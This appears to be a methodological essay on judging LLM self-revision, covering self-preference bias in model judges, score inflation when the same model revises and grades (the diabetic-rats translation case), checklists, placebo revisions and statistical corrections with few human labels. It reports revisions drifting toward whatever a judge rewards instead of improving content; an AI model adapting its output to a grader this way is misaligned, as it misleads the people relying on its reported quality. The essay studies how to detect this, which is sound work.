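Stroganov had models rewrite their own system prompts and decide when to stop, and ran a small blind comparison of the changes they adopted. For each sampled change, the model generated new answers to a question it had used to test the new prompt, under both the old prompt and the new one. A judge compared the unlabelled answers in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

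| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 76 | 18 | 16 | 42 |

Sixteen of the comparisons covered a model's first change, from an empty prompt to one it had written itself. The self-written prompt won nine, the empty prompt won five, and two were undecided. If the two prompts were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to five about 42% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 35% to 87%, so the experiment can't show whether writing such a prompt usually helps.

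The results for single models are also weaker evidence than they look. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as Opus's seven to one about 7% of the time, and one at least as uneven as GPT-5.1's three to eight about 23% of the time. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, but Opus's ten comparisons cover only five changes, with two questions for each.

GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders on none of the 20 pairs. A judge guessing at random would have done so on about ten, so GPT-4o must have been choosing by position. Stroganov takes this result to mean that the model's edits left its answers effectively unchanged. The answers may have been equally good, but GPT-4o may instead be too poor a judge to see the difference. Adding a few pairs with a known difference, such as an answer with a key paragraph deleted, would help show which explanation is right.

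In every case, the model that wrote the answers also judged them, which breaks the fourth rule above. Stroganov acknowledges that the comparison therefore tests whether a model can detect a difference in its own output, not whether the output improved.

A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance but not a judge's bias. An evaluator needs about 194 stable verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 preference at the usual 5% significance level. Only 34 of Stroganov's 76 verdicts were stable, and at that rate, getting 194 would take more than 430 pairs. Detecting a 75–25 preference would take only about 30 stable verdicts.

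### Early evidence that models favour their own text

Evaluators usually choose a judge from another family to avoid self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, with summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Each model chose between its own summary and another model's or a person's, without being told who had written either.

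"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" showed that models favour their own summaries without needing to establish which summaries were better. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with 60% confidence, then GPT-3.5, applying the same standard to the same pairs, should have preferred its own with 40% confidence. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew roughly in line with their ability to recognise it. This suggests that models favour their own writing partly because they recognise it, although the researchers say the correlation doesn't prove this.

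Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied what happens when such a judge guides revision. (They are not the group behind *Phantom Gains*.) Six models refined translations, short texts and mathematical solutions for up to ten rounds. In the translation task, each model marked the errors in its own translation, deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum score of −25. It then rewrote the translation and kept the new version only if it gave that version a higher score.

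GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes but no longer did. Its first translation described four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation called the rats "non-diabetic" but still said they had developed diabetes. The human score was again −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect score of 0.

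On average, GPT-4's and Gemini's scores for their own translations rose from round to round, but scores from BLEURT, a metric that compares a translation with a human reference, did not. A graduate student also rated 100 translations from each of three models, 50 from the start and 50 from the tenth round. The gap between the model's score and the student's grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

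Xu and colleagues attribute the growth to self-bias, but keeping whichever version scores highest would inflate the scores even without it, because the version kept also tends to be the most overrated. If eleven equally good translations received scores with random errors of about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 4.8 points too high on average. Using a judge from another model family to pick the winner would produce the same inflation. The final comparison therefore needs scores that were not used in the selection.

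### When the preference is deserved

A model that writes better than its rivals should prefer its own text, but people can disagree about whether its summary or translation is better. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using mathematics, code and factual questions with answer keys, and looking at pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it in 86% of cases.

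The two figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. They are less reassuring for judging revisions, where the most important errors are the ones the writer missed. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict reduced the preference for wrong answers, most of all in models trained for long reasoning.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of a judge's harmful preference for its own wrong answers arises because a model that fails a question is likely to judge answers to it poorly, whoever wrote them. They therefore repeated the comparison with another model's wrong answer to the same question in place of the judge's own. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only the 19-point difference can count as self-preference.

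Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The remainder was no longer statistically significant in about half of the experiments. When the researchers repeated the news-summary experiment using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse, GPT-4 favoured its own weaker summaries less than weaker summaries by other models. Reasoning did not consistently reduce self-preference, and Qwen models sometimes showed more when they reasoned.

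Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier. Studies of newer ones still find a preference, of varying size:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes models ranking one another's medical answers. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first, on average, than the other judges did. For Claude Opus 5 the difference was 0.97, but its answers also came first in 69.3% of all judgments, so much of its high opinion of them was deserved.
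- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human raters and with six control judges. By that standard, GPT-5 favoured responses from the older GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6.
- *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of coding sessions, one by each model. They picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% each judge backed its own family, and in 5% each backed the other. Half of the self-favouring came from the most subjective measure, pleasantness. Both judges still preferred GPT-5.5 overall.

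The second and third results support using a judge from another family, since a newer model from the same company may share the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern among multimodal models, with a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models.

All of these studies compare one model's text with another's, but in self-correction the same model usually writes both drafts. If that model is also the judge, a bias toward its own style should favour neither draft, unless revision makes the text more typical of the model. That could happen because the second draft follows the model's own critique as well as the user's request. If a person wrote the first draft and the model revised it, ordinary self-preference favours the revision.

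*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) is the closest test of revision, and it found no clear bias by models toward their own drafts. It used drafts that broke an instruction, such as one to write in capital letters, and paired each with an edit that a checking program had confirmed as a fix. Either the model that had written the draft, still in its original conversation, or a model from another family then accepted or rejected the edit. Over 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the good fixes to their own drafts, while models from another family rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

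Models in this test were not noticeably defensive about their own writing. When they rejected a fix, they almost always named a flaw, such as an added name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme. But the four models were small or mid-tier, and the outside judges varied widely in strictness, which could hide an authorship effect. The edits were also simple and checkable, whereas a judge has far more freedom when deciding which of two essays is better argued.

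### Checklists

Replacing one overall preference with many narrow questions reduces that freedom. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including South Korean university essay questions and California bar exam essays. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. For an essay that must explain hate crimes using several supplied passages, one item is whether the response correctly identified the phenomenon described in the first passage.

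Some checklists came from the institutions that set the questions. For the rest, language models drafted items from the problem and a reference answer, and the researchers reviewed and rewrote them. GPT-4.1 then checked each reference answer against its checklist, and the researchers dropped the 1.1% of items that the answers failed. Experts with doctorates examined 854 items and considered 96.1% of them appropriate.

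GPT-4.1 also marked the models' responses. A response passes only if it satisfies every item, so one that improves from four items to nine out of ten still scores zero. The models could revise up to four times, either unguided or with feedback naming the items they had failed:

| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, unguided | Fifth answer, targeted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
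| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Unguided revision raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.8 points and lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 0.1 (the table's rounded scores suggest 0.2). Gemini's gain is a net 18 problems in 1,000, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if 40 problems improved and 22 got worse, but could easily do so if 140 improved and 122 got worse. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have largely stopped looking for errors. Its reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first answer, and in one example its later reasoning mostly confirmed that the existing solution was sound.

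With targeted feedback, most of the larger models came close to a perfect score, so they could make the changes once they were told what was missing. Showing them the whole checklist, without saying which items they had failed, produced scores in between. Gemini reached 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2% instead of 4.6%. But neither model was given the checklist before its first answer. As with the weak first prompt in Self-Refine, part of the gain would probably disappear if the original request had included the criteria.

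A checklist is a partial answer key made by people. The items in this benchmark draw on knowledge from examiners, reference answers and reviewers, and the near-perfect scores depend on giving the model that knowledge. Someone evaluating unlabelled work has to supply that knowledge, preferably by writing the items before seeing either draft and with help from whoever needs the work done. If a model writes the items alone, they reflect only what that model rates as important.

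Narrow questions don't remove self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-5's marking of its own medical answers with its marking of answers from three models of similar ability. GPT-5 wrongly credited its own answers with meeting criteria they had missed 1.26 to 1.52 times as often as it did the other models' answers. The judge for a checklist should therefore also come from a different model family.

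### Improvement or adaptation to the judge

Even a careful judge can give a revised draft a higher score when it is no better than the original, because revision may have moved it towards whatever the judge rewards, such as headings, a confident tone or extra length. The risk is greatest when the same judge guides the revision and evaluates the result, as GPT-4 did with the diabetic rats.

The easiest test is to have a model that took no part in the revision judge the drafts again. If the gain disappears, the original score probably reflected adaptation to the first judge. If it remains, the case for improvement is stronger but not settled, because models share many errors and both judges may favor longer answers. A second, blind judgment is useful even from the same model. GPT-5.1 had tested and adopted all its new prompts, yet in Stroganov's comparison it more often preferred the more concise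 answers written under the old ones.

Withheld criteria provide better evidence. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models half of the checklist items as feedback and withheld the rest. The models dealt with the items they had seen but struggled with the others. Scoring only the first half would have made the answers look nearly complete. An evaluator can likewise use half of a checklist during revision and keep the other half for the final score. A gain on both halves is hard to explain as adaptation to the items the model saw.

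Placebo revisions, which lengthen or reformat a draft without changing its content, are also a useful control. If the judge picks these over the originals about as often as it picks real revisions, its verdicts are not evidence that the real revisions improved the content.

These tests do not replace a measure from outside the judging models. In the translation study, BLEURT and the human rater showed that the scores were inflated. Xu and colleagues also found that refinement had made the text more fluent and easier to understand, so a higher score can reflect a real improvement in something other than what the user asked for. An evaluator can detect this by having people rate a small sample separately for accuracy and style, and can use the same ratings to correct the judge's average error.

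## Using a small number of labels where they count most

An expert who has no time to mark 1,000 answers can often mark 60. If the aim is to estimate the net change in accuracy, all 60 should be answers that changed during revision. An unchanged answer is either right both times or wrong both times, so labelling it can't alter the estimate.

The same rule holds whenever two systems answer the same items. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared classifiers under 108 conditions on nine datasets. Labels on the items where the classifiers disagreed were always enough to identify the most accurate one.

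### Estimating the net change from changed answers

1. List the items whose answer changed, treating equivalent forms as the same answer. Include items that had a readable answer only once.
2. Draw a random sample of m items from that list.
3. Have an expert say which of the two answers is right, if either, without knowing which came first.
4. Score each item +1 for a repair, −1 for a loss and 0 for a change from one wrong answer to another.

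The estimate is the change rate multiplied by the average score:

estimated Δ = D × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)/m

Its standard error is about D × SD/√m, where SD is the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose revision changes 120 of 1,000 answers and an expert labels 60 of them, finding 27 repairs, 21 losses and 12 changes between wrong answers. If a repair scores 1, a loss −1 and any other change 0, the average score is (27 − 21)/60 = 0.1, so the estimated gain in accuracy is 0.12 × 0.1, or 1.2 percentage points. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the estimated gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

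If the expert had spread the 60 labels over all 1,000 items, about 53 would have gone to unchanged answers, and the standard error would have been about 4.0 points. With labels spread this way, the expert would need about 500 to match the precision of the first design.

Even the better design leaves the sign unsettled, because a 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to +3.9 points. The number of labels that would settle it depends on whether the evaluator wants to know about these 1,000 items or about future work of the same kind. If the scores keep the same proportions, the requirements are roughly these:

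| Question | Changed answers to label |
|---|---|
| Did accuracy rise on these 1,000 items, with 95% confidence? | 87 |
| Did it rise on these items, with certainty? | 110 |
| Does revision raise accuracy on this kind of work, with 95% confidence? | 304, from about 2,500 items |
| The same, planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain | 620, from about 5,200 items |

The first figure is lower than the third because only 120 answers changed in this batch, and a sample of 87 leaves only 33 of them unlabeled. The standard error of 1.4 points is calculated as if the sample came from an unlimited supply. After 110 labels, repairs would outnumber losses by 11 with only ten answers left, so the remaining labels could not reverse the result.

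An evaluator who keeps labelling until the confidence interval excludes zero will find false gains and losses too often, so it is best to fix the number of labels in advance. The rule for certainty, however, is safe to apply after any number of labels. It is a simple case of Kuboyama's stopping test, which checks whether any possible values of the missing labels could change the winner.

### What labels on changed answers leave out

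The sample of changed answers gives repairs and losses as shares of all items, here 5.4% and 4.2%. Converting these to recovery and harm rates requires the initial accuracy, which can't be determined from this sample. If 80% of the first answers were right, the recovery rate is 5.4/20, or 27%, and the harm rate is 4.2/80, or 5.3%. If only 60% were right, the rates are 13.5% and 7%.

Labelling some unchanged answers makes it possible to estimate initial accuracy. Suppose the expert marks 60 of the 880 unchanged answers and finds 51 right, or 85%. Unchanged right answers then make up about 74.8% of all items. Adding the 4.2% that revision changed from right to wrong gives an initial accuracy of 79%, with a standard error of about 4 points. This puts the harm rate fairly reliably at 5% to 6%. The recovery rate could still be between 19% and 42%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the number of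 repairs, because few first answers were wrong.

Some other measures, such as the F1 score, also depend on unchanged answers. An evaluator may prefer F1 to accuracy on a yes-or-no task where "yes" is rare. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them truly positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items, and labels on those three show that the second classifier is more accurate by one item. The first classifier's F1 score can still be higher than the second's (0.20 against 0) or lower (0.80 against 0.86), depending on where the other three positives fall among the seven items on which the classifiers agree.

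In 3,200 comparisons on batches of 500 items, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues needed an average of 55 labels for the items on which the classifiers disagreed. With their most efficient ordering, another 20 labels on items where the classifiers agreed were enough to choose a classifier whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the better one's.

Comparing confidence rankings takes far more labels. When Kuboyama compared how well classifiers placed their errors among their least confident answers, labels on the answers where the classifiers disagreed weren't enough to settle any of the 108 choices. The smallest set that was enough contained 56% to 57% of all labels on average. A sample of changed answers is therefore not enough to compare confidence signals for a gate.

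### Testing whether repairs outnumber losses

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether chance could explain the gap between repairs and losses. If revision were equally likely to repair an answer and to spoil one, each such item would be like a coin toss. With b repairs and c losses, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × Pr(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c fair tosses)

with a maximum of 1. The 27 repairs and 21 losses in the example give p = 0.47, so a gap at least this large would be common if revision had no net effect. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 items, eight fixes and one break. The p-value is 2 × (1 + 9)/512, or about 0.04. A lopsided result on nine items can be stronger evidence than a nearly even one on 48.

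The test distinguishes between two net losses in Zhang's counts that might otherwise look alike. Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ had 122 repairs and 159 losses, which gives p ≈ 0.03, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K had 27 repairs and 31 losses, which gives p ≈ 0.69.

An evaluator can also work out in advance how small a change the data could reveal. *PolyRoute* (2026) gives an approximation for paired comparisons. At the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detection, it becomes

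smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

where n is the number of items and d the share that revision either repairs or spoils. With 1,000 fully labelled items and d = 9.6%, as in the example, the limit is about 2.7 points. Detecting a one-point gain, which is about what a strong model might show, would take some 7,500 items at that value of d, or 1,600 if d were only 2%.

Comparing the mix of repairs and losses between two procedures is harder still. Xu and colleagues found that such transition measures need about ten times as much data as accuracy does. In a pilot with 112 problems, two self-training methods each produced about 24 gains and losses combined. Losses made up 42% for one method and 54% for the other. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 249 gains and losses per method. With 1,163 problems, the shares were 42% and 38%, which reversed the apparent order,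 and the difference was still not significant.

Their problems were deliberately close to the limit of the model's ability, where gains and losses are most common. An ordinary set of questions would produce fewer gains and losses, so it would need to be larger. Their accuracy figures also reflected shifts too small to count as a gain or loss. The factor of ten may not apply to revision, where the net change depends only on repairs and losses. The warning about small pilots still applies, because a difference in harm and recovery rates between two revision prompts can easily be noise.

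### Correcting a judge with a few labels

A model judge can score every changed answer at little cost, but its verdicts may lean towards one version. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small labelled sample to remove that lean. The estimate is

average judge score on all items + average of (label − judge score) on the labelled items

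Suppose a judge scores all 120 changed answers in the example and finds 66 repairs and 30 losses. Its average score is 0.30, an apparent gain of 3.6 points. On the 60 answers that the expert also labelled, the judge finds 16 more repairs than losses, while the expert finds only 6 more. The judge's average on those answers is therefore too high by 10/60, or 0.167. Subtracting this from 0.30 gives a corrected average of 0.133, and multiplying by the change rate gives a gain of 1.6 points.

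The correction also reduces the uncertainty if the judge usually agrees with the expert. If the differences between label and judge score have a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 0.89 for the labels alone, the standard error falls from 1.4 to 0.9 points. A poor judge could increase the standard error, so a refined version called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight the less informative they are, and relies on the labels alone if the scores are useless.

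Two conditions are easy to break. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must be independent of the labelled data, which rules out tuning the judge's prompt on the same 60 answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most uses of the method in AI evaluation also assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label next. An evaluator who uses earlier results to pick out likely losses for labelling needs a method that accounts for that selection.

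Another correction starts from the judge's error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to model judges. Let p be the share of answers the judge calls right, q₁ the share of right answers it accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. The true accuracy is then

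(p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones and accepts 78% of all answers, the model's accuracy is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 80%.

Using the same pair of judge error rates for first and revised answers can make a drop in accuracy look like a gain. Suppose revision lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%, but the revised answers have more polished explanations, so the judge accepts half of the wrong ones instead of 30%. The judge then accepts 81.2% of all revised answers. Correcting that figure with the original error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 85.3%, which is an apparent gain of 5.3 points even though accuracy fell by 2.

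Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observed a reversal of this kind when comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with an answer key. The figures show Gemma's lead in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
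| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, correcting with shared error rates gave estimates worse than the raw verdicts, with confidence intervals that clearly excluded the true answer. Using separate rates avoided this false confidence, but one interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. Both judges were barely better than guessing at telling Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones, and no formula can recover much from such verdicts. A judge's error rates probably differ less between two drafts by one model than between two models, but confirming that requires labels on both drafts.

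It may be better to use the labels to grade the answers directly than to correct a judge's estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. If the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, it must be correct at least 85% of the time when true accuracy is 50%, and about 89% when true accuracy is 80%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

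On Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the average bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to detect the effect of a typical revision.

The correction is more useful when the judge is accurate and the number of items is very large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The study tested the model on 164 labelled pairs, where it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Even three false matches in 94 matter when real matches are rare. If the model called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2.2%.

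At the extreme, a judge may report no failures at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this outcome for an automated transaction agent and concludes that, without independent human data, it sets no upper limit on the true failure rate. Similarly, a judge that finds no losses among revised answers may be unable to recognise them.

### When the labels come from a different task

An evaluator with no labels for the work itself may borrow them from a benchmark. Whether a correction survives the move depends on what changes. The table applies the judge from the earlier example to two new tasks, using corrections learned on a benchmark where half the answers are right:

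| Task | True accuracy | Judge's figure | Prediction-powered estimate | Error-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Easier work, same judge error rates | 80% | 78% | 68% | 80% |
| Harder work, judge accepts half of wrong answers | 40% | 66% | 56% | 60% |

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the benchmark's 10-point excess everywhere, which is wrong once accuracy changes. The error-rate correction allows for a change in accuracy, so Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it here. However, it fails when the new answers are harder for the judge to assess.

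Judges vary in this way even within one benchmark. Fiedler measured a judge's quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. Mistral Large scored 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology when judging Gemma 3's answers.

The accuracy of the majority answer changes just as sharply with difficulty. Xu and colleagues used the majority answer among eight samples as a training label for Qwen3-8B. That answer was right 91% to 95% of the time on the easiest of three problem sets, 70% to 81% on a harder one, and 26% to 30% on AIME. Checking only the easiest set would have made the majority answer look almost as reliable as an answer key, although it was usually wrong on AIME. In one training run, the majority answer became more accurate on the training problems and more samples agreed with it, while the share of the model's test answers that ran into the token limit rose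 from 47% to 96%.

Problems that nobody has solved are likely to resemble the hardest benchmark more than the easiest. Before relying on a borrowed proxy, an evaluator should at least test it on several benchmarks of different difficulty to see whether its error rates change. Thirty labels from the work itself can reveal a large failure that thousands of benchmark labels would not, but thirty are too few to rule out a small one.

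### What to report

- The number of items, the change rate, and how often answers changed when the model ran again without revision.
- How many changed answers people labelled, how the evaluator chose them, and whether the labellers knew which answer came first.
- The raw counts of repairs, losses and changes between wrong answers, which let readers run McNemar's test themselves.
- The estimated net change with a confidence interval, and whether the interval describes this batch or future work.
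- Initial accuracy, harm rate and recovery rate, each with its own interval, if people also labelled unchanged answers.
- For a corrected judge, the method, the number of labels behind it, and the judge's error rates on first and revised answers separately.
- The tasks on which the evaluator checked each proxy, and how they differ from the work in question.
- The smallest change the sample could have detected. If the interval includes zero, the report should say that the direction is unknown, since a small sample can easily miss a real gain or loss.
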